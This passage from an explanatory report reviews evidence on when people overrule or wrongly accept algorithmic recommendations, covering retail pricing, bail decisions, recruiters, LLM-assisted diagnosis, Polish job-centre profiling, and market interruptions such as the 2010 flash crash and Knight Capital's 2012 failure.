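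Overrides did about as well as the algorithm on average, and the better ones helped much more than the average override. The ranking is useful because it uses only forecasts that Zalando has before the new price takes effect, but it is less useful for predicting how much money is at stake. The lower half in the second experiment should resemble the products in the first, yet the gain from blocking overrides was 10% in one experiment and 237% in the other.

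The managers may have been hampered most by the rule that their discounts must apply in every country. Suppose a coat sells well at full price in Sweden and hardly at all in Spain. A manager who takes 30% off in both countries gains some Spanish sales but gives up 30% of the price on every Swedish sale, whereas the algorithm can discount the coat in Spain alone. In both experiments, blocking the overrides made prices vary more between countries. If the rule explains most of the harm, the company's procedure is more at fault than the judgement of its managers, who may know a good deal about fashion but can't act on it one country at a time.

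Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Higher prices left many clothes unsold, and Zalando may have had to discount them more heavily later. Moreover, the algorithm maximises profit subject to a revenue target. A company that values revenue for its own sake might accept the managers' discounts even where they add nothing to profit.

Overrides can also affect later recommendations. *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), the consultancy CRA's summary of a theoretical paper, points out that a manager who changes a price also changes the sales data from which the algorithm learns. If she always discounts raincoats in October, the algorithm never gets data on how many would have sold at full price that month. This is an example of the selective labels problem, and a two-week experiment is too short to measure it.

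Managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, also cut prices more than the company's clearance-pricing software recommended. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then extended it to other countries but left the final decision to each country's manager. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that in the winter 2010 sales, managers followed the recommendation in 61% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores and in 46% of cases in countries with franchises. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. In one week, the median recommended cut was zero, and the median actual cut was about 20%.

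The managers seem to have been following an old rule of thumb. Before the system arrived, they cut a price if the stock would otherwise last beyond the end of the sales. They overruled the system more often when the stock would take longer to run out, as the old rule would lead them to do. But a shop can earn more by leaving some clothes unsold than by cutting the price to sell them all. If 100 shirts are left, selling 70 at €20 brings in €1,400, while selling all 100 at €12 brings in €1,200. Zara paid the managers in proportion to revenue, so they also stood to gain from the higher figure.

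In summer 2011 Zara changed the screen to show each manager how much revenue the sales had brought in relative to the initial value of the stock, which had no clear effect. A year later it added the manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then followed the system about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers in the other countries. The increase was largest among those who had followed it least. Revenue relative to stock was also higher in 2013 than in 2010, but many other things changed in those three years. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca tried to explain the overrides and didn't estimate their cost. The case that the overrides were costly depends on the 2008 pilot and on the managers' attachment to a rule that doesn't maximise revenue.

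Managers sometimes err by setting prices too high. In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, a pharmacy chain gave store managers authority over prices. They made little use of it for two months, then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Sales and revenue fell significantly, and fell most under less experienced managers and in stores with little competition. In follow-up laboratory experiments, participants raised prices further when they had to click to see how demand would respond. Practice with immediate feedback reduced the bias.

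The pharmacy chain's profit could have risen even though its revenue fell. Suppose a drug costs the chain $80 a pack. If the chain sells 100 packs at $100, revenue is $10,000 and profit is $2,000. If it sells 85 packs at $110, revenue drops to $9,350 but profit rises to $2,550. The losses in the experiment may well have been real, but profit would be a better measure than revenue.

### Salespeople who can bargain

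At some firms, salespeople agree a price with each customer, so there are no fixed prices to override. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a model of each salesperson at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. Each model learned how its salesperson had priced past orders and applied that policy consistently to new ones. In a field experiment, the company showed salespeople the price from their own model while they prepared a quote. According to *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a thesis on the same work, this raised profit on the quotes by up to 10%, or about $1.3 million a year.

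The model had less information than the salesperson, but its advantage was consistency, as with the models that imitated the weaker bail judges. The thesis also simulated a mixed policy, which used the model's price most of the time and the salesperson's where the model lacked important information. This policy was more profitable than relying on the model or the salesperson alone. Salespeople did better than the model on uncommon products and with unfamiliar clients.

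The value of bargaining also depends on how good the starting price is. Robert Phillips, Serdar Simsek and Garrett van Ryzin studied a large car-loan company whose local salespeople could depart from head office's list prices. Columbia Business School's *Dealing in Data* (2014) reports that this discretion raised profits by about 10%. But if head office had used its existing data to set a separate price for each market, profits could have been up to 27% higher than those the salespeople achieved.

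The $110 is based on prices that customers paid, while the $140 is a projection of how they would have responded to prices nobody offered them. Salespeople might also add something if they could bargain from the better prices, though Phillips expects much less. Still, a firm that compares its salespeople only with a crude price list will overrate them.

### Where managers helped

| Study | Decision | Who overrode | Design | Effect | Where overrides helped |
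|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Whom to hire | Recruiters | Comparison of recruiters at the same location | More exceptions went with 6–7% shorter tenure (per standard deviation) | No group identified |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Which car parts to drop | Buyers | Overrides ignored in random stores, 12 months | Overrides cut profitability by 5.77% | New products |
| Kesavan and colleagues | Demand forecasts for spare parts | Merchants | Field experiment, 17,476 products | Adjustments raised profit by 4.92% | New and high-margin products, large suppliers |
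| Fildes and colleagues | Demand forecasts | Company forecasters | Comparison of forecasts with actual sales | Mixed effect on accuracy | Large and downward adjustments |
| Huelden and colleagues, first experiment | Fashion discounts | Category managers | Unpromising overrides blocked at random, 15 days | Blocking raised profit by 237% | No group identified |
| Huelden and colleagues, second experiment | Fashion discounts | Category managers | All overrides blocked at random, 13 days | No significant effect on profit | Overrides with better predicted margins |
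| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca | Clearance prices | Country managers | Analysis of pricing records | Cost of overrides not estimated | No group identified |
| *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* | Drug prices | Store managers | Field experiment | Sales and revenue fell | No group identified |
| Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer | Aluminium prices | Salespeople | Model's price shown during quotes, plus simulation | Showing the price raised profit by up to 10% | Uncommon products, unfamiliar clients |
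| Columbia Business School | Car-loan prices | Local salespeople | Statistical analysis of past loans | Discretion raised profit by about 10% over list prices | No group identified |

The clearest pattern is that people helped most where the software had little relevant data. This was true of new parts in both spare-parts experiments and of uncommon products at the aluminium company. The audits in Senegal also fit, since inspectors did better than the formula on firms without third-party records. But the studies are not fully independent, because Kesavan and Kushwaha worked on both spare-parts experiments. Nobody has shown that the profitable overrides at Zalando involved new or unusual clothes.

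Most of the high-margin products were established ones with plenty of data, so the gains on them need another explanation. Merchants may have taken more care where more money was at stake. Among established products, they adjusted forecasts about as often for high-margin as for low-margin ones (82% and 79%), but they changed the high-margin forecasts more, by an average of 17% compared with 13%.

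The results in the table are mixed on whether overrides help the firm on average. Two experiments, at the car-parts retailer and the spare-parts chain, were the only ones to compare a full set of human changes with automation across the whole product range, and they had opposite results. The second Zalando experiment found no clear effect on profit. A firm therefore learns little from another company's average. It can learn more by ranking its own managers' overrides in advance, as Zalando did, and then blocking some at random to test the ranking.

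## Why do people overrule sound recommendations and accept faulty ones?

People who review a system's recommendations overrule sound ones and accept faulty ones for partly different reasons. An office can therefore make both errors often, and a measure that reduces one may increase the other.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, presented as an AI's answer, and participants had to say whether it was correct. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules printed at the bottom of the screen. In a table that took specialist knowledge to read, 79% of participants rejected a correct figure. Most participants were too trusting with some tables and too suspicious with another, probably because they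 did not understand those tables well enough to judge.

### Losing faith in the better forecaster

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments on how people respond to seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

In the first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used real business students' application data to predict how each student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. A second group saw the model's results on 15 students, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's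 on ten new students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentile points of the student's actual rank.

The model was the better choice in every group. It would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen it outperform their own forecasts. They were also less confident in it, at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't. Seeing their own, larger errors made no clear difference to their confidence in themselves.

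Some of this reluctance to use the model is understandable. In the practice round, the model missed by 23 percentile points on average and participants by 27. Anyone who watches a model miss by that much sees a poor forecaster, and may not notice that her own guesses are four points worse. That excuse doesn't apply to a second task, in which participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. People were off by about eight places and the model by about four, yet those who had seen the model's results were still less likely to choose it. Among participants who had seen the model win, the difference could have been due to chance in the first run of this experiment, with 410 people, but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the repeat because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

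Overconfidence also seems to play a part. When participants could earn the bonus for estimates within 20 points of the truth instead of five, fewer of them chose the model. The easier target raised their confidence in themselves without changing their opinion of the model. People were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although this comparison comes from separate experiments. In most offices, the person reviewing the algorithm is the one whose judgement it might replace.

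These experiments measured whether people would adopt a model for a whole batch of forecasts, not whether they would overrule it in particular cases. A bail judge who distrusts a formula can still follow it most of the time. The participants were also novices with only a few dollars at stake. A later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, so people who refuse to use a model in the laboratory might instead make small adjustments to its output at work.

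People may forgive human errors more easily because they expect a person to learn from them. In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. The assumption is correct, however, for many tools used in courts and tax offices. A points formula that misjudges a certain kind of defendant will repeat the error until somebody changes the formula. That is a good reason to watch for that error, but not to prefer a forecaster who makes more errors overall.

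Later reviews suggest that aversion is weaker and less general than the early experiments implied. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found that consumers responded less favourably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person judging AI would respond more favourably than a random person in the comparison group about 44% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

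Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), tries to explain why some experiments find that people prefer algorithms. It covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. They avoid it when they think it is less capable.

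If that is right, people should show little aversion to automated sales forecasts. Yet the merchants at the spare-parts chain changed most of the software's forecasts, and profits rose. They may simply have believed they knew something useful. Frequent overrides are therefore poor evidence of aversion, unless people would have done better by accepting the recommendations.

### Who takes the blame

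An official who trusts a tool completely may still overrule it because of the consequences she would face for a mistake. Albright studied this using a change in Kentucky's bail law in June 2011.

The state already had a formula that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of missing court or being rearrested. Fewer than 6 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Pretrial officers could tell the judge the risk level over the phone, but without advice. The new law kept the formula and added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

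Judges became more lenient with the defendants covered by the recommendation. Before the law, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got bail without a money condition, and that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group. Albright also compared defendants scoring just under 14 points with those scoring just over, before and after the change. For these marginal cases, the share of lenient decisions rose by 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%, an increase of about 40%.

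Part of that rise may have come from the law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases and that, after adjusting for the rest, the recommendation itself had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. The paper's headline figure of 30% to 40% comes from this range.

The recommendation contained no information about the defendant beyond the risk level, so it should not have changed the decisions of judges who wanted only a prediction. The clearest cases are people accused of a misdemeanour who had none of the formula's risk factors. A judge hardly needs a formula to see that they are low-risk, yet lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

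Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made one kind of mistake cheaper. If a judge releases somebody who then commits a crime, everyone can see her error. If she demands money and the defendant stays in jail because he can't pay, nobody can show that he would have behaved. Let m be the chance of misconduct after lenient bail and d the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail. Let M be what visible misconduct costs the judge and D what detention costs her. She demands money if

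mM > dD.

Suppose d is 50%, D is 1 and M is 5. The judge then demands money from any defendant with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If a recommendation to be lenient lets her share the blame, so that M falls to 3, her threshold rises to about 17%. A defendant with a 13% chance of misconduct is now released without paying, although nobody's estimate of his risk has changed.

This explanation fits the results, but Albright didn't measure blame. Judges may instead have read the recommendation as an instruction from the legislature, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. The more direct evidence is anecdotal. After New York changed its bail laws, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to kill, and the district attorney faced calls for his own removal, partly because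 the bail was out of line with the risk assessment.

The Milwaukee case suggests that a tool can also increase the blame a judge faces. If it recommends detention, a judge who releases the defendant takes on more blame than she would with no tool. Fear of blame can therefore make the same official overrule sound advice to be lenient and accept faulty advice to be harsh. It might also explain why the weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter with unrelated defendants after a notorious case. Albright notes that release rates fell by half when the immigration detention tool described earlier stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

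A recommendation doesn't remove the pressure on judges. After the law changed, Kentucky judges still imposed a money condition in roughly half of the cases where the recommendation was against one. Albright studied the judges' decisions, not what released defendants did next, so we can't tell from the study how many of the remaining overrides, or of those the judges stopped making, were mistakes.

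### How a faulty output gets through

Automation bias means accepting an automated output without adequate checking, including when it is wrong. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she stops a benefit because of a mistaken automated recommendation, and an error of omission if she overlooks a child in danger because the risk score is low. Robodebt was mostly a different failure, because the scheme had removed the officers who could have checked its output.

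A reviewer who sees a risk score of 8 before opening the file starts from that number, and people usually adjust too little from such an anchor. She may also read the file looking for reasons why the score is 8. A second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. If both start from the same output, they may agree because of it. Beck and colleagues warn that, for this reason, studies that use agreement between reviewers to measure quality can overstate it.

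Checking also takes effort, and the same effort catches fewer errors as the system improves. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and always finds an error if there is one. A reviewer will find an error every two and a half hours on average if the system is wrong in one file out of ten, but only every 50 hours if it is wrong in one out of 200. A conscientious reviewer might keep checking, but her manager would see only one correction from more than a week of work.

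Even conscientious people probably accept some faulty recommendations because their attention lapses. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on laboratory evidence that people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She was writing about operators of industrial plants, but a clerk reviewing a long queue of mostly correct decisions faces the same difficulty. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency mainly appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

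People also lose skill over the years. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who only monitors a plant loses the practice needed to run it, yet has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. The same could happen to a loan officer who has spent five years approving software's decisions. The software has handled the routine applications she would have learned from and left her the unusual ones, so she may miss a problem even when she reads the file carefully.

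Staff catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves, but the total number of uncaught errors can still fall. If a system errs in 20 cases out of 100 and staff catch half of the errors, 10 get through. If a better system errs in 2 and staff catch only a tenth, 1.8 get through on average. The danger is greater when the better system breaks or circumstances change. If its error rate jumps to 20% and staff still catch only a tenth of the errors, 18 get through.

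### Recruiters with a better and a worse algorithm

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions, and tests the idea on professional recruiters. The argument resembles the model by Athey and colleagues in which people work less when the AI is more reliable. In Dell'Acqua's version, a person can follow the algorithm or make the effort to find the right answer. The person makes the effort only if the value to them of a correct decision, multiplied by the chance that the algorithm is wrong, outweighs the effort.

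Suppose a reviewer finds it worthwhile to check a file only when the algorithm's chance of being wrong is above 10%. A weak algorithm has a 25% chance of being wrong on each of 100 files, so she checks them all and corrects every error. A better algorithm has a 5% chance of being wrong on 90 files and a 40% chance on the other 10. She checks only those 10, and an average of 4.5 errors remain among the other 90. The better algorithm makes an average of 8.5 errors, compared with 25 for the weak one, but more errors remain in the final decisions.

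The result depends on the assumption that a person who checks always gets the answer right. Under that assumption, algorithm aversion is useful, because somebody who underrates the algorithm checks more often. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model leaves out people who trust themselves too much and overrule an algorithm that is more accurate than they are.

In the experiment, 181 recruiters each screened 44 applications for a software job, judging candidates on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a known right answer. Each recruiter was randomly assigned to work alone or with an algorithm that was right about 75%, about 85% or practically 100% of the time. The instructions stated the algorithm's accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The approximate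 results below leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Practically 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% one, but about as long as recruiters with no algorithm. The weaker algorithm therefore seems to have made people work harder than usual. A second measure of effort, how often recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, hardly differed between the groups.

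The evidence that the weaker algorithm led to better decisions is thin. The one-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Recruiters using the weaker algorithm did better by a wider margin on a ten-point scale that also accounts for how sure they were, but that result is only borderline significant. The advantage came mostly from more experienced recruiters, who did better than their less experienced colleagues with the 75% algorithm but worse with the more accurate ones.

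Neither combination of recruiter and algorithm would give an employer the most accurate decisions. On its own, the 85% accurate algorithm would have been right about 11 percentage points more often than the recruiters were with its help. In this experiment, needless overrides did more harm than missed errors. Recruiters overruled even the near-perfect algorithm about 15% of the time, and nearly all of those overrides were mistakes.

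The table also allows a rough estimate of how good the overrides of the 85% algorithm were. Recruiters overruled it in about 26 cases out of 100, and the net result was 11 more errors, which implies that roughly 8 overrides were right and 18 wrong. That success rate of about 30% is well short of the one half they needed to break even. (The estimate shouldn't carry much weight. The same sum for the 75% algorithm implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its errors, which is hard to believe.)

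### Advice that fits a stereotype

Public officials may trust an automated recommendation too much when it concerns one group of people and too little when it concerns another. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits a stereotype. They tested for selective adherence and automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023).

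In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, each participant made a staffing decision about teachers using a predicted score that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others read that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments provided no evidence of automation bias.

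That null result shows only that the word "algorithm" gave the advice no extra authority. People might still follow both kinds of advice too readily, which a comparison between them can't detect. The experiment also lasted a few minutes, so it couldn't reproduce the boredom and loss of skill that build up over months of mostly correct outputs.

The second experiment did find selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a negative stereotype of an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It ran shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used a discriminatory risk algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities.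 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public, or the second experiment's result may have been a fluke. One positive finding in two tests is reason to look for selective adherence, but not enough to assume it is common.

Where officials do treat recommendations differently by group, ordinary statistics could easily fail to show it. Suppose a system flags 20 people in each of two groups for investigation, and half of the flags in each group are wrong. An official accepts every flag in the minority group but cancels 10 in the majority group, picking them no better than at random. She has overruled a quarter of all the flags, which looks like active supervision. The number of errors is still 20, since she has cancelled five wrong flags and five right ones. But the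 minority group now has 10 people wrongly under investigation, while the majority group has five.

### Fewer than one override in a hundred

In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A computer calculated each person's profile from their answers to 24 questions on topics such as age, education, disability and willingness to work. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. A clerk could change the result if she thought it was wrong.

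Clerks overrode Poland's profiling system in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. Its researchers attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had used a regulation to set data collection rules that required a statute. The profiling ended the following year.

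The Polish case is often cited as an example of automation bias. The clerks' reasons support that reading, but the override rate alone does not, because Poland had no independent measure of which profiles were right. Suppose clerks override 10 profiles out of 1,000. If those 10 are the only ones the system got wrong, the clerks have corrected every error. If the system got 200 wrong, they have missed at least 190.

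A low override rate can also hide disagreement. A clerk could have worded a question to get the profile she wanted, much as some pretrial officers in Virginia adjusted their entries. Or she may have seen that a profile was wrong but left it unchanged because no better help was available in her town. Telling her to be more vigilant would then achieve nothing, because she had already noticed the error.

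High override rates are also hard to interpret, since frequent overrides lowered profits at the car-parts retailer but raised them at the spare-parts chain. To find out whether staff are catching errors, an agency needs to know the right answer in a sample of cases, including cases where nobody intervened.

### Advice from language models

A language model can give a reviewer its reasons in fluent prose as well as a score, which might help her spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. The 2025 experiments mostly extend the older findings to this kind of advice.

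Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, so training hadn't made them immune to faulty advice. But the others had correct advice throughout, so some of the gap may reflect help that the first group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. A third group with no advice would have separated these two effects.

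Beck and colleagues wrote their suggestions by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that a language model had made on similar tables. Their experiment therefore tests how people handle realistic errors in suggestions labelled as AI output, without any conversation or explanation. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, as one would expect if people avoid effort. They missed more errors but also made fewer needless corrections, and their overall accuracy was no lower than that of the other participants (68% against 66%).

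Two other results fit the older research less well. Some participants began with three wrong figures and others with three correct ones, but this made no difference to how they treated the remaining seven. Dietvorst and colleagues would predict that early errors put people off. The results probably differ because their participants saw the right answer after each forecast, whereas Beck's had to spot the errors themselves and may have missed them. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no effect, though it was worth only 75 pence.

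About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted wrong figures more often. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. Attitudes weren't assigned at random, so sceptics may differ from other participants in other ways.

Suspicion helps when most of a system's output is faulty, and four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that offices should hire sceptics. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct outputs, while a more trusting colleague catches 60% and wrongly rejects 20%. On seven figures of which four are wrong, the sceptic makes 2.1 mistakes on average and her colleague 2.2. On 100 outputs of which five are wrong, the sceptic makes 30 on average and her colleague 21.

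## What happens when people interrupt automated trading and investing?

Trading programs send orders faster than anyone can read them, whereas a clerk who checks an automated benefit decision has time to read the file. The chance that the clerk will step in doesn't change the claimant's income, but traders who expect an intervention change their orders first, which moves the price. An expected intervention can therefore do harm even if it never happens.

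### Four ways to interrupt a market

A trading firm can use a kill switch to cut a program off from the market. An exchange can halt trading in one security or in all of them, and it can later cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices. A regulator can ban a whole type of trade.

| Tool | Who uses it | What sets it off | Where human judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Trading firm | A member of staff, or a preset limit on losses or positions | On the day, unless the switch is automatic |
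| Trading halt | Exchange | Usually a preset change in price | Beforehand, in writing the rule |
| Cancelled trades | Exchange | A review after the trades | Afterwards, within whatever standards exist |
| Ban | Regulator | A decision by officials | Throughout |

Most trading halts aren't overrides in the strict sense, because they follow preset rules rather than a decision made on the day. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that in the United States, a rule called a circuit breaker stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%.

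A drawback of fixed rules is that traders who know them can plan around them. If officials instead decide case by case, traders have to guess the decision, and some will stay out of the market until they know it.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators. The details below come from an edited summary of that report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

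The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. Some months earlier, the same company had made a sale at least as large, partly by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

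Trading volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Suppose ordinary investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, so a target of 9% of volume is 900 contracts. If high-frequency traders pass another 20,000 among themselves, the target rises to 2,700, although there are no new buyers.

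By 2:45:28, the price had dropped more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic rule at the CME then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept running until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of its total after the pause, while the price was recovering. The pause seems to have worked by giving other traders time to place buy orders, since it didn't stop the program that had set off the fall. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally that followed. CME had an interest in saying so because it ran the pause, but the regulators' staff also judged it effective. Nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause, but the price had dropped 1.7% in the 15 seconds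 before it and hardly any buyers were left, so a further fall seems more likely than a spontaneous recovery.

Pauses made things worse in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to work out whether the price data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms switched to trading by hand but could follow only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A significant number left the market altogether.

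Each firm that paused had good reason to be cautious, but together they left sellers without buyers. Some sell orders were filled at placeholder quotes, which dealers post far from the real price when they don't want to trade, and shares sold for a penny. The CME's pause had stopped everyone at once, so no one could sell while buyers were deciding what to do, but the share dealers paused separately and the selling continued in the meantime.

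### Cancelling trades afterwards

Between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel all these trades. This rescued people who had sold good shares for pennies, but it penalised some of the buyers the market had needed.

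Suppose a share falls from $40 to $14, and a dealer buys 10,000. As the price recovers, she sells them at $30 and makes $160,000. The exchange then cancels her purchase, because $14 is 65% below the earlier price, but lets her sale stand, because $30 is only 25% below it. She now owes 10,000 shares that she doesn't have. If she has to buy them at $40, she loses $100,000. A dealer who foresees this may not buy at $14.

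Traders told the regulators' staff that they hadn't known where the exchanges would set the cutoff for canceling trades, and that the process for setting it was opaque. In the futures market, by contrast, the CME didn't cancel or reprice any trades from that day, according to Duffy's (2010) Senate testimony. But its prices had moved much less, so it had fewer absurd trades to deal with.

American regulators responded by replacing some of this judgement with rules. They approved more objective standards for cancelling trades, and a trial of circuit breakers that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. The new cancellation standards could still produce unfair results in particular cases, but dealers could work out beforehand which of their trades would stand.

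### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty program that its staff failed to stop in time. The SEC describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers, and a technician had installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the code and never retested the function. So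 when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it sent out new ones without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned an error in the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

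Staff then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those servers too.

Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they concentrated on finding the cause, though they could have stopped the trading without knowing it. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute the program ran. Suppose a needless ten-minute disconnection costs a firm $1 million in lost business, while a necessary one saves $100 million. Disconnecting then breaks even when the chance of a serious fault is about 1%, so staff should disconnect the system even if they think the chance is only 2%.

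An automatic limit would have been faster still. One of Knight's trading groups already had a control that shut down some of its strategies when losses passed a set amount. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 required brokers to block orders that would take them past preset financial limits, but Knight hadn't connected any such limit to this software. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under that rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

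Knight's program was broken, and the rest of the market was better off without its orders. On 6 May 2010, by contrast, most of the programs that stopped were working properly. Their owners were alarmed by the market, and automatic shutdowns at many firms helped to drain it of buyers. A kill switch that reacts to a firm's own behaviour, for example by comparing the orders the firm sends with those its customers placed, would have caught Knight's error without shutting down dealers whose programs were working in a crash.

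### When a halt speeds up the fall

Suppose an investor has borrowed money to buy shares, and the market is down 6%. If the decline reaches 7%, trading will stop, and she won't be able to sell for at least 15 minutes. She may therefore sell now, which pushes the market closer to 7%. This tendency of traders to sell sooner because they expect a halt, making the halt more likely, is called the magnet effect.

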